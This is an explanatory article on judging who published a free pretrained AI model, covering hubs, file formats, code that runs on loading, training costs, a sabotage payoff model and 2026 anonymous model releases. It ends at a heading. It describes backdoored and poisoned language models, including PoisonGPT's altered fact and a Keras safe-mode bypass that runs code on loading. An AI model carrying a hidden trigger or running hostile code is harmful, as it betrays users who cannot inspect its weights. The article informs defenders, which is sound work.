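# Who made this model? Judging the publisher of a free pretrained model

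## What a downloader receives and whom they must trust

A pretrained AI model is a neural network that someone has already trained, often at great expense, and that other people can use without repeating the training. Companies, universities and individuals publish many such models online for free. Anyone can download the files, run them on their own computer, alter them and build products on them. The download contains a very large set of numbers and a few smaller files, none of which proves who trained the model, what data they used, or whether anyone changed it afterward. The record of those facts is called the model's provenance. A downloader usually has to piece it together from sources outside the files, starting with the publisher's name on the download page.

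That page normally sits on a model hub, a site where publishers upload models and users download them. The publisher is the person or organisation whose account releases the model, and may not have trained it. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues compared eight hubs in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model* (2022) and found that they differ mainly in who may contribute. Some hubs carry only their owner's models, some restrict who can submit, and open hubs accept uploads from anybody. The largest, an open hub run by the company Hugging Face, held 60,904 models at the time. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues report in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) that it held about 2.1 million by January 2026, and they consider manual review impractical at that scale.

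### The account, the card and the weights

Setting up an organisation account on Hugging Face starts with a web form, according to its *Managing organizations*. Some organisation pages also show a "verified" badge, which requires a verified domain name and a paid plan, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. The badge is therefore decent evidence that the account's owner controls a particular web address, but it is no evidence about the model. Its absence means little, since a respectable laboratory may not pay for the plan.

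The model card, below the account name, is a text file in which the publisher describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should cover intended uses, limitations, training details, datasets and test results. Publishers can leave any of this out or skip the card altogether, since Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says it is optional. If a publisher lists a dataset in the block of labels at the top of the card, the page around the card displays the line "Datasets used to train:" with a link. This line is the publisher's claim, but because it appears in the hub's typeface, a visitor could easily think the hub had established it.

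The downloader also receives the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. On Hugging Face, these now usually come in a file format named safetensors. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header and then the numbers. The header lists each grid of numbers (a tensor) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. It also has room for free-text notes, in which whoever saves the file can write anything. An example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* takes up about 29 gigabytes across six files, with entries such as "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight". That name gives the tensor's position in the network but doesn't help explain what its numbers do.

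The main difference between a model and ordinary free software is that a reviewer can't read a model's weights to find out what it will do. People write source code in steps that other people can follow, so a reviewer who worries that a program sends files to a stranger can look for the lines that open a connection, though reviewers do miss things. Weights have no such lines. The model turns a prompt into numbers and passes them through one grid after another, and the answer comes from billions of small operations combined. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, studied 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that use pretrained models, and found that some developers added models to a project just to benchmark or validate one already in it. Such testing is a sensible substitute for reading, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to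 try.

An attacker can exploit this gap with a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition, the trigger. The trigger might be a word, a topic or a situation. A coding assistant could write sound code for everyone except users who mention one particular company. A tester who never comes across the trigger sees a normal model. Jiang and colleagues point to earlier research in which attackers tampered with a model without lowering its performance, and in which a backdoor still worked after someone else had trained the model further. A good test score therefore does not rule out a backdoor. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues thought that abuse of pretrained models was rare compared with abuse of ordinary software, but they expected it to increase.

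### Copies of copies

A base model is one that somebody trained from scratch at high cost. Other people make cheaper models from it, and a downloader may well be looking at one of these derived models.

A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. An adapter is a small, separate set of weights that does a similar job when attached to the base model, so the user needs both. A merge combines two or more existing models into one, often by averaging their weights in some way, and can require no training. A compressed copy, usually labeled "quantized", stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put compressed copies in a separate repository (the folder of files behind one model page) and link them back to the original.

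Each of these steps adds someone to trust. Hugging Face's example of a merged model combines two others, one from an account named Endevor and one from an account named l3utterfly. The second has "mistral-7b" in its name, which suggests that it was built on a model from the French company Mistral. If the name is accurate, anyone who downloads the merged model relies on the person who merged it, both of those accounts, Mistral, and the maker of any model that the Endevor model was built on.

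The publisher also fills in the link to the parent model. Hugging Face can guess whether the child is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a compressed copy, but it does not say that it compares the two sets of weights. The downloader can't check the link simply by comparing files, because fine-tuning changes the weights and compression rewrites nearly all of them, so even an honest compressed copy will not match its original byte for byte. Someone who downloads a stranger's compressed copy of a famous laboratory's model is therefore trusting the stranger as well as the laboratory.

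### What runs when a model loads

To use a model's weights, a program has to build the network and put the numbers in their places. The repository also holds a configuration file, with entries such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and tokenizer files, which set out how to cut text into the pieces that the model processes. Users of Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, fetch the weights and the configuration with a single call. The library builds a network of the right shape with random numbers in it, then replaces those with the downloaded weights. For a common type of model, the code that builds the network is part of the library already on the user's machine, and the publisher supplies none of it.

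This arrangement doesn't work for new designs. If a laboratory invents a different way of handling word order, for example, the library has no code for it, so the laboratory has to ship its own Python files with the weights. To run them, the user turns on a setting named trust_remote_code. Siddiq and colleagues explain that the files then run with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, which is enough to read documents, steal passwords or open a connection to somebody else's computer. They found such custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Their worked example is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known free models of 2025, so the presence of custom code is not a sign of bad faith.

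People can in principle check the code, since it is readable, unlike weights, but there is a lot of it. The researchers collected 128,487 Python files across five hubs and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. One automated checker flagged 7.70% of the Hugging Face repositories that had custom code, but about four in five of its findings there concerned careless error handling, which is much less serious than an attack.

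Some organisations decide which model code to run based on who published it. Exoscale's *Trusted model providers* states that the cloud company runs custom model code only if it comes from a predefined list of publishers. NVIDIA's *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils* documents a tool with a similar built-in list, which includes Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Such a list does not protect against malicious code if an attacker takes over a listed publisher's account.

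Some file formats also allow code to hide in the weights file itself. Pickle, the old standard in Python, stores whole program objects and can execute instructions while restoring them. Attackers have exploited this, and malicious pickle files have appeared on hubs. The table follows the classification in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) and adds safetensors, based on Hugging Face's specification.

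| Format | What the file holds | Can loading it run the publisher's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, without restrictions | Python objects of any kind | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, in PyTorch's weights-only mode | Weights | The loader accepts only tensors and simple values |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes, by design |
| Keras, in "safe mode" | Weights and a text description of the network | The design forbids it; researchers found ways round |
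| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a limited set of operations | Unlikely |
| Safetensors | Weights and a short header | No |

A Keras file can run an attacker's code even though it describes the network in text. Digregorio and colleagues wrote a description in which one "layer" was the name of a standard Python function that starts other programs. Keras looked up the name, found the function and ran it, even with safe mode on. The researchers found six such holes in Keras and Skops, another format with a reputation for safety, and the maintainers have since fixed them. When the team uploaded its attacks to Hugging Face, with permission, the hub labelled two of the Skops files "Safe". None of its scanners could read that format, and it had counted the lack of warnings as a pass. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

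Safetensors avoids this problem because its files hold no description of the network for a loader to act on. Hugging Face confirmed in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) that it is the hub's default format. For most downloads this has removed the crudest danger, but two gaps remain. First, loading a model still requires code that builds the network, and if that code comes from the repository, the user must again trust the publisher's Python. The setting that asks for the user's consent to run such code can also fail. GCVE's *PYSEC-2026-41* records a flaw in Diffusers, a library for image generators, that let a repository run its code without that consent. Second, the format checks how the numbers are packed but not what the numbers are, so a valid safetensors file can contain a backdoored model.

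### Running it at home or renting it

A downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware. Its publisher can harm the user through hostile code that runs when the model is loaded, or through bad answers from the model. Bad outputs can also harm the machine if the user runs programs the model has written or lets it operate other software. The publisher never sees the user's prompts unless code around the model passes them on, because the weights themselves cannot send data.

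A hosted model runs on somebody else's computers, and the user reaches it through a website or a programming interface. The operator then bears the risk of loading code, which is why Exoscale keeps its list. The user still depends on the outputs and now also hands over the prompts, because the operator's machines have to process them. Policy and law govern whether the operator stores or shares the prompts, but the user cannot check this from outside. The operator can also replace the model overnight without changing its name, whereas a downloaded file stays the same until its owner replaces it. For someone with confidential documents and doubts about a publisher, downloading is usually the better choice in this respect, provided the format is safe and no custom code comes with it.

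### Three questions

Siddiq and colleagues describe a circle of assumptions on the hubs. Users trust the platform's defaults and are swayed by download counts, the platform trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors rely on the platform to do the checking. To avoid relying on these assumptions, a downloader has to ask three separate questions: who published the model, whether these are the files they published, and whether what they published is sound.

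An account name, a badge or a statement on a company's own website helps identify the publisher. It does not prove that the files are theirs, because a thief with a stolen password can upload under a respected name, and someone can tamper with a copy on its way to the user. Repositories also change after publication, which is why Hugging Face advises users who load custom code to request one exact revision of it. A publisher can also sign the files cryptographically, but Hugging Face warns in *Pickle Scanning* that its signing feature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe. Whether the model is sound depends on its training, its data and every earlier model in the chain.

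Suppose a hospital downloads a model from the account of a university laboratory it has worked with for years. The laboratory confirms by telephone that the account is its own, so the hospital knows who the publisher is. But two days earlier someone stole a researcher's password and replaced the weights, so the hospital has a stranger's files. The laboratory discovers this and restores its signed version, and the hospital downloads again. It now has the laboratory's own files, but the laboratory built its model by fine-tuning a base model from an account that nobody there had looked into, and that base model contained a backdoor. An anonymous hobbyist's model on the same hub might have been safe.

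## The economic argument: why a costly model from nobody looks suspicious

A downloader who can't read a model's weights can still ask who would have paid for them. Training a large model costs millions of dollars, so when a good one turns up for free under an unknown name, people wonder what the giver gets out of it. The argument for suspicion runs as follows:

1. Training a capable model from scratch costs a great deal.
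2. Whoever pays for the training wants a return.
3. The ordinary returns (sales, reputation, recruitment, research credit) all need a name.
4. So someone who pays for a capable model and gives it away unnamed has an unusual motive.

The argument also rests on a seldom-stated assumption that the account publishing the model belongs to whoever paid for the training. That is often false on an open hub full of fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies. An unusual motive also need not be hostile. For example, an engineer who releases a model against her employer's rules has an unusual reason for staying anonymous, but her model may be sound.

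### What training costs

Developers usually estimate the cost of training by multiplying the number of GPU-hours by a rental price. One GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour. The number of hours depends mainly on the size of the model, measured in parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and the amount of text it trains on, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations needed is 6 × parameters × tokens.

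A private person can now afford to train a small model. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 2 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10²² operations. The training used 22,514 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, which the paper prices at $0.31 an hour, for a total of about $6,900. A model from a shorter run costing $4,400 scored slightly higher on average across 15 tests than Qwen2-1.5B, a 2024 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper estimates that reproducing Qwen2-1.5B would cost $84,000, about 19 times as much. Part of that gap comes from better methods and part from the low rent on consumer cards.

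Luo and colleagues also estimated the cost of 13 other small models, at about $16,000 to $1.5 million each. Most of these estimates are probably too low, because the team assumed that chips ran at close to ideal efficiency when a developer had not published its computing time. For a mid-sized model, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000 for the complete training pipeline.

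*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects published figures for larger models. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, gives its own figures in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the software developer Simon Willison compared them with the figures for Meta's Llama 3.1. For frontier models, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates by the research institute Epoch AI up to July 2026. An asterisk in the table marks a cost calculated by multiplying published hours by $2, the hourly rate DeepSeek assumed.

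| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost of the final run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 22,514 | $6,900 | Luo and colleagues |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 221,184 | $719,000 | Luo and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 460,000 | $1.5 million | Luo and colleagues |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | about 1.4 million | about $2.75 million | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Apertus | 70 billion | about 6 million | about $12 million* | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
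| gpt-oss | 120 billion | 2.1 million | $4.2 million* | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $62 million* | Willison |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| Costliest run to July 2026 | – | – | hundreds of millions | Poleg |

The asterisked costs are rough. Apertus was trained on a newer chip that Luo and colleagues price at $4 an hour, and using that price would double its estimated cost. DeepSeek-V3 is cheap for its size because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

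Size is a poor guide to a model's training cost. Luo and colleagues estimate that Instella, a 3-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker AMD, cost about $100,000 to train, a fifteenth of their figure for Llama 3.2 at the same size. Test scores are a poor guide too. Puro-2B averaged 57.8 on the 15 tests and Llama 3.2 averaged 52.2, although Llama's training cost more than 200 times as much. The Puro team has not fully checked whether its training data contains test questions. A downloader can count an anonymous model's parameters from the file header, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model was trained on, so the downloader can only guess at the cost.

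If a developer publishes its token count, outsiders can check a claimed cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, so the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported looks plausible. The predicted cost, $2.9 million, was lower than DeepSeek's figure, mostly because the calculation used a lower hourly price.

Frontier models cost far more than this to train. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI's summary of the study projected training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027. Poleg finds that costs have risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year. That is a bit slower than the earlier trend, though the data cover only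 some models.

Premise 1 therefore holds for models with tens of billions of parameters or more. It is close to false for a 2-billion-parameter model that took $6,900 of computing to train. Some people spend about that much on a motorcycle, so we don't need a conspiracy to explain why someone would give such a model away.

### The final run and everything before it

The $5.576 million that DeepSeek reports for training V3 can mislead because it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It covers $5.328 million for the main training, $238,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000 for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. All of these figures assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

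The laboratory then built R1, its reasoning model, on top of V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost of that work at $294,000: $202,000 for an experimental forerunner named R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. That figure understates the full cost of the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that it comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base. DeepSeek's own totals for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the team's preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

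Outside estimates of the full cost of V3 range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Better evidence exists for other companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

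If DeepSeek's share fell within the same range, V3's $5.6 million would imply computing costs of roughly $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek was not among the three companies, and the percentages cover about a year of each company's spending rather than a single model. It also excludes salaries, which Epoch AI put at 29% to 49% of development costs for the frontier models it studied.

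*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the hidden work behind the open Olmo models. The theory of post-training is less developed than that of the main training run, so the team had to repeat experiments to find good settings for each base model. One set of trials needed about 18 hours on 64 chips per job, but took several days because the machines kept failing.

These hidden costs strengthen the argument for frontier models, because developing one takes staff, failed experiments and several times the price of the final run, which would be hard for an anonymous person to arrange in secret. But someone who copies a known method can skip much of this. Luo and colleagues published their code, data lists and settings, so the next team can start from a method that works. A latecomer can also train on a stronger model's answers. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over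 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way. Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their spending into final runs than leaders do, since they have less to discover. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, so the size of the saving remains unclear.

### Ordinary reasons to give a model away

Premise 2 is mostly true, but the return can be indirect. A company may give away a model to sell a hosted version, technical support, rented machines or the chips the model runs on. A free model can also take customers from a rival that charges for a similar one. It attracts engineers who have used the company's work, and outsiders find its faults without being paid. Giving models away doesn't prevent a company from making money. MiniMax and Z.ai have published most of their models, and both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

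Universities want research credit. The Puro team published a paper about its model and, on the first page, thanked the investment firm Yanfu for donating computing. Governments and public institutes may want a model that handles their languages well or that they can run without a foreign supplier. Some people train models because they enjoy it, though that is a more convincing reason to spend $6,900 than $6 million.

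Premise 3 is weaker, because a company may eventually need to put its name on a model to earn a return, but it doesn't need to on the first day. In a stealth release, a company withholds its name for a time so that users judge the model without knowing the brand. The company can then claim the model if it does well or quietly drop it if it does badly. A model released without its maker's name, such as Hunter Alpha or Ox Alpha, could therefore have a commercial purpose.

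A pseudonymous publisher can also earn a reputation. An account that has published reliable compressed models for three years has followers, and it would lose them if it released something malicious. The economic argument depends on whether the publisher has a reputation it would be sorry to lose, so a new account with a company-sounding name may have less at stake than an old pseudonymous one.

Some makers have reasons to stay anonymous that don't threaten the user. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point to a growing number of lawsuits over the use of copyrighted work in training. A maker with pirated books in its data may prefer not to put its name on the model. The same may be true of a maker that trained on a competitor's answers against that competitor's terms, or an employee who used the company's machines over a weekend.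 The employee did not pay for the model, and premise 2 doesn't cover someone who gives away what another party paid for.

### A name as a bond

A company's name can reassure buyers even if the company isn't virtuous. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued that when buyers can't check quality beforehand and no court will enforce the promise, a seller will deliver good quality only if it earns more from staying honest than from cheating once. Buyers pay a trusted seller somewhat more than its costs, and the seller permanently loses that extra income when they find out it has cheated.

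Suppose a company earns an extra $10 million a year because customers trust its name. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million, today. Cheating would end that income, so it makes sense only if it brings in more than $200 million at once. Economists therefore describe reputation as a bond, a deposit that the company forfeits if it misbehaves. Klein and Leffler also explained that such firms spend heavily on things with no resale value, like a famous logo, because customers can see that the firm would lose that money if it cheated.

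This account is harder to apply to a free model, because users pay no premium for it, so the bond has to come from the publisher's other business. A company with millions of paying customers has plenty to lose if one of its free models steals passwords. A laboratory that gives everything away has less money at stake, though its researchers still risk their careers.

A larger problem is that Klein and Leffler assumed buyers learn a product's quality after they buy it. That is true of a sandwich, but a user with a backdoored model may never trigger the backdoor, or may suffer the harm and never trace it to the model. The bond protects users only to the extent that somebody is likely to discover the cheating and connect it with the publisher.

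Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) helps explain why spending on training is not itself a sign of good faith. In Spence's model, employers can't tell productive workers from unproductive ones, so they use schooling as a signal. Suppose an unproductive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a productive one 2, while a unit of schooling costs the unproductive worker 1 and the productive worker 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the productive worker gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying, which is more than the 1 available without it. The unproductive worker would get only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, and so chooses not to. The signal works because it costs more for the workers employers want to screen out.

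A saboteur pays the same for a GPU-hour as an honest laboratory does, so an expensive model is evidence that its maker had money and only very weak evidence of what the maker wanted. But an honest publisher risks less by putting a valuable name on a model, because it expects to keep its reputation, while a saboteur has to expect some chance of losing it.

### What sabotage pays

A simple formula brings these pieces together. Let *d* be the chance that somebody discovers the sabotage before it does its work, *V* the gain to the saboteur if it succeeds, *R* the reputation lost on discovery and *C* the cost of carrying it out. The expected payoff is

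(1 − *d*)*V* − *dR* − *C*.

The next table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, and holds *d* at 10%. The break-even column gives the value of *d* above which sabotage stops being profitable, (*V* − *C*) ÷ (*V* + *R*).

| Saboteur | *V* | *R* | *C* | Payoff | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known firm, changing its own new model | 50 | 2,000 | 0.1 | −155.1 | 2.4% |
| Anonymous individual, training from scratch | 0.5 | 0 | 5.6 | −5.15 | never pays |
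| Anonymous individual, altering somebody else's model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | +0.445 | 99% |
| State behind a front, training from scratch | 500 | 50 | 5.6 | +439.4 | 90% |

The known firm was going to train the model anyway, so its *C* is only the cost of planting the backdoor. *R* deters the firm, because even a 3% chance of discovery makes the scheme a losing one. The firm also risks discovery after the sabotage has worked, which the formula leaves out. A further 20% chance of that would raise the expected loss of reputation from $200 million to $560 million.

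The anonymous individual has an account worth nothing and can open another tomorrow, but the cost of training a model of DeepSeek-V3's class himself would stop him. The economic argument works best in this case, because a poor criminal is unlikely to have made an expensive model himself.

But he can download a good free model, change it and upload the result instead of training his own. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* by altering a single fact in another group's model. *C* is then only the cost of the change, perhaps a few thousand dollars or less, and sabotage pays unless discovery is almost certain. Honest projects show the scale of the saving. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was adapted for Southeast Asian languages with about 76,000 GPU-hours of further training, while Apertus, a model of the same size trained from scratch, took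 about 6 million. The adaptation used just over 1% as many GPU-hours, and it was a much more thorough change than a backdoor would need.

The premise that pretrained models are expensive to make can help the saboteur. If he removes the references to the original and describes the model as his own, users see something that must have cost millions and assume that a serious organisation made it.

A state can easily afford $5.6 million. Its *R* is low in the example because investigators would have to trace the model back through a front, and because an intelligence service expects some embarrassment. Even if the state paid $300 million for a frontier-scale run, the payoff would still be $145 million. High cost therefore rules out poor attackers but not rich ones, whom people who make the economic argument tend to fear most. A state could also alter an existing model, and probably would unless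 it wanted a large following under a new name.

The bond can also give false reassurance about a known firm. If *R* falls from $2 billion to $20 million, as it might for a company close to bankruptcy, the payoff rises from −$155 million to about +$43 million. A government could compensate a firm for the risk, or threaten it with something worse than a lost reputation. It could also secretly own the firm, as the CIA and West German intelligence owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG.

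The argument is weaker for a company's employees, who don't own the reputation they would damage. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, fired an intern for interfering with a training run. The risk of losing a job and perhaps being prosecuted may seriously deter an insider, but the insider has far less to lose than the $2 billion in the table.

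### Five explanations for one anonymous model

If an unknown account publishes a model that performs as well as one that cost $5 million to train, there are at least five possible explanations. A known firm may be testing it in secret. Somebody may have leaked it from a company. It may be a relabelled copy of a public model, perhaps with some further training. An independent group may have trained it on donated computing. Or a covert sponsor, such as an intelligence service, may have paid for the training.

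We can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each explanation on evidence. We start with a guess at how common each explanation is, multiply it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. For example, we might guess that of 1,000 anonymous models, 850 are relabelled copies, 115 come from donated computing, 20 are secret tests, 10 are leaks and 5 have covert sponsors. No survey provides these numbers, which reflect only that copying is easier than everything else.

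Now suppose that 80% of secret tests, leaks and covertly sponsored models reach the $5 million level, along with 40% of copies, because people like to copy good models. Suppose also that only 2% of donated projects reach it, because donated computing is rarely enough. That leaves 16 secret tests, 8 leaks, 340 copies, about 2 donated projects and 4 covertly sponsored models. The covertly sponsored models now make up 4 in 370, or 1.1%, up from 0.5%.

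The table adds two more pieces of evidence. The first is that a lineage test, which looks for signs that one model derives from another, finds no match with any public model. We assume this happens for 5% of copies, because the test sometimes misses them, and for 90% of everything else. The second is that nobody claims the model for six months. We assume the chance of this is 5% for a secret test, 30% for a donated project and 90% for the rest. The figure for a secret test is low because companies usually want the credit eventually.

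| Explanation | At the start | After seeing it is costly | After the lineage test finds no match | After six months of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test by a known firm | 2.0% | 4.3% | 32.5% | 2.7% |
| Leak | 1.0% | 2.2% | 16.3% | 24.6% |
| Relabelled copy | 85.0% | 91.8% | 38.4% | 58.0% |
| Donated computing | 11.5% | 0.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Covert sponsor | 0.5% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 12.3% |

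The cost evidence makes donated computing unlikely, but it doesn't help distinguish a secret test from a covert sponsor. A secret test was four times as likely as a covert sponsor before considering cost, and it still is, because a large company and a state can both afford the bill. A leak also remains plausible, since a company would have paid for the training. A relabelled copy becomes slightly more likely, since someone else paid to train the original. For a small model like Puro-2B, the cost evidence would not count even against a donated project.

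A downloader cares more about whether the model is harmful than about who paid for it, and knowing who paid doesn't settle whether it is harmful. A covert sponsor might only want a popular model that reflects well on its country, while a relabelled copy might carry a thief's backdoor. Suppose sabotage is present in 30% of covertly sponsored models, 2% of copies, 1% of leaks, 0.5% of donated projects and 0.1% of secret tests. The overall chance of sabotage then rises only from 1.9% to 2.2% when the downloader learns that the model is costly, and relabelled copies still account for about 84% of that chance.

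The lineage test and the six months of silence raise the chance of sabotage to about 5%, which would be far too high for a hospital or a bank. Covert sponsors now account for nearly three-quarters of that chance, so the economic argument deserves most weight when a model is costly, seems original and remains unclaimed long after a company would have wanted the credit.

Even then, the result depends heavily on the starting guess about how common covert sponsors are. If there were 50 among the 1,000 models instead of 5, with correspondingly fewer copies, the 12.3% in the last column would become 59%. If there were one in every 2,000 models, it would be 1.4%. A downloader can't tell from the price of training which of these is nearest the truth.

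## Case reports: anonymous models and who was behind them

Past cases might help show how often an anonymous model has a covert sponsor, which training costs can't settle. At least ten capable models appeared anonymously in 2026, and the makers of nine are now known.

Most of the ten appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to models run by many companies, or on OpenCode, an open-source coding assistant that lets users choose a model. All nine identified models were hosted while they were anonymous, so users could not download their weights. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets the service withhold a provider's name from users if the provider asks, so OpenRouter itself knows who the provider is.

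### The stealth releases of 2026

Companies were testing models anonymously before 2026. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) describes how OpenAI offered OpenRouter a trial of an unreleased model in April 2025. The model's error messages and message numbers matched OpenAI's usual formats and had to be disguised within 24 hours. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, adds that Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA have run similar tests.

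Pony Alpha appeared on OpenRouter in February 2026. Five days later the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now named Z.ai, confirmed that the model was part of its GLM-5 system, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Hunter Alpha followed in March and belonged to Xiaomi, which is better known for phones and electric cars.

Three more anonymous models appeared in April. HappyHorse, a video generator, went straight onto a leaderboard where people judge clips without knowing which model made them. It overtook models from ByteDance and Kuaishou to take first place, and a few days later Alibaba confirmed that one of its teams had built it. Elephant Alpha turned out to be Ant Group's Ling-2.6-flash. Its appearance date, 11 April, is less certain than the others because it comes from an AI-generated article, gentic.news' *Mystery 100B-Parameter 'Elephant Alpha' Model Appears Atop OpenRouter Leaderboard*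 (2026). Owl Alpha was released on 28 April, according to Design for Online's *Owl Alpha*, and Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* attributes it to Meituan, a large Chinese technology group.

The busiest release, Ox Alpha, came in August and also belonged to Z.ai. Omen Alpha appeared on OpenCode's paid plan on 4 September. IT之家's *匿名AI模型再现* (2026) reported the next day that OpenCode's data page listed the model under "zhipu", a strong hint but not confirmation. OpenRouter's *Stealth* lists two more models from September, Union Alpha and Space Bunny Alpha. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) identifies their makers as Unbiased and MiniMax.

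The latest case is HungerG, which appeared on the coding platforms OpenCode and Qoder and reached the top three on OpenCode by weekly use. City News Service's *StepFun Claims 'HungerG' Ahead of Flagship AI Model Launch* reports that the Shanghai company StepFun then claimed it as an early version of its next model, Step 5. StepFun had launched Step 5 by 3 December and promised to publish the weights later, according to *StepFun выпустила ИИ-модель Step 5 с 600 млрд параметров* (2026).

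A dash in the table marks a detail that these sources don't give.

| Model | Appeared in 2026 | Where and on what terms | Main guesses | Owner | Days until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | February | OpenRouter | – | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | OpenRouter; free, provider logs prompts and may use them to improve the model | DeepSeek | Xiaomi | 7 |
| HappyHorse | April | Video leaderboard with blind comparisons | – | Alibaba | a few |
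| Elephant Alpha | about 11 April | OpenRouter | – | Ant Group | – |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April | OpenRouter; free, prompts logged for model improvement | – | Meituan | – |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | OpenRouter and OpenCode; free, conflicting terms on prompts | Z.ai, Xiaomi, Microsoft, Google, DeepSeek | Z.ai | 6 |
| Omen Alpha | 4 September | OpenCode; $10 monthly plan | Z.ai | unconfirmed on 5 September | – |
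| Union Alpha | 16 September | OpenRouter; free, provider may keep prompts but not train on them | – | Unbiased | – |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September | OpenRouter; same terms as Union Alpha | – | MiniMax | – |
| HungerG | by November | OpenCode and Qoder | – | StepFun | – |

### Hunter Alpha

According to its page, Hunter Alpha had a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens. It was also free. An engineer who builds AI agents told Reuters that this combination stood out because models with such long context windows usually cost a lot to run.

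Many people guessed that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek. Chinese media expected DeepSeek's next model to have similar specifications, and when Reuters questioned the chatbot, it gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, as DeepSeek's own chatbot did. When asked who had made it, the chatbot replied that it knew only its name, its size and the length of its context window. On 18 March, Xiaomi's MiMo team announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The mistake was understandable, since Luo Fuli, who runs the team, is a former DeepSeek researcher. A chatbot's answers about itself are poor evidence of who made it, because its maker can train it to give any answer.

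Reports of the model's use vary. OpenRouter's statistics showed more than 160 billion tokens by Sunday 15 March, according to a news report reposted by LexisNexis (2026). Xiaomi's team later put the total above a trillion. Both figures could be right, but only if use sped up greatly in the last few days, and the larger one comes from the company promoting the model.

Much of the traffic came from coding tools and agent programs such as OpenClaw, which break a job into steps and send the model whatever files each step requires. According to a notice on Hunter Alpha's page, prompts and answers "are logged by the provider and may be used to improve the model". A programmer who used an agent on an employer's code was therefore giving that code to an unknown company and letting the company use it to improve its model.

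### Ox Alpha

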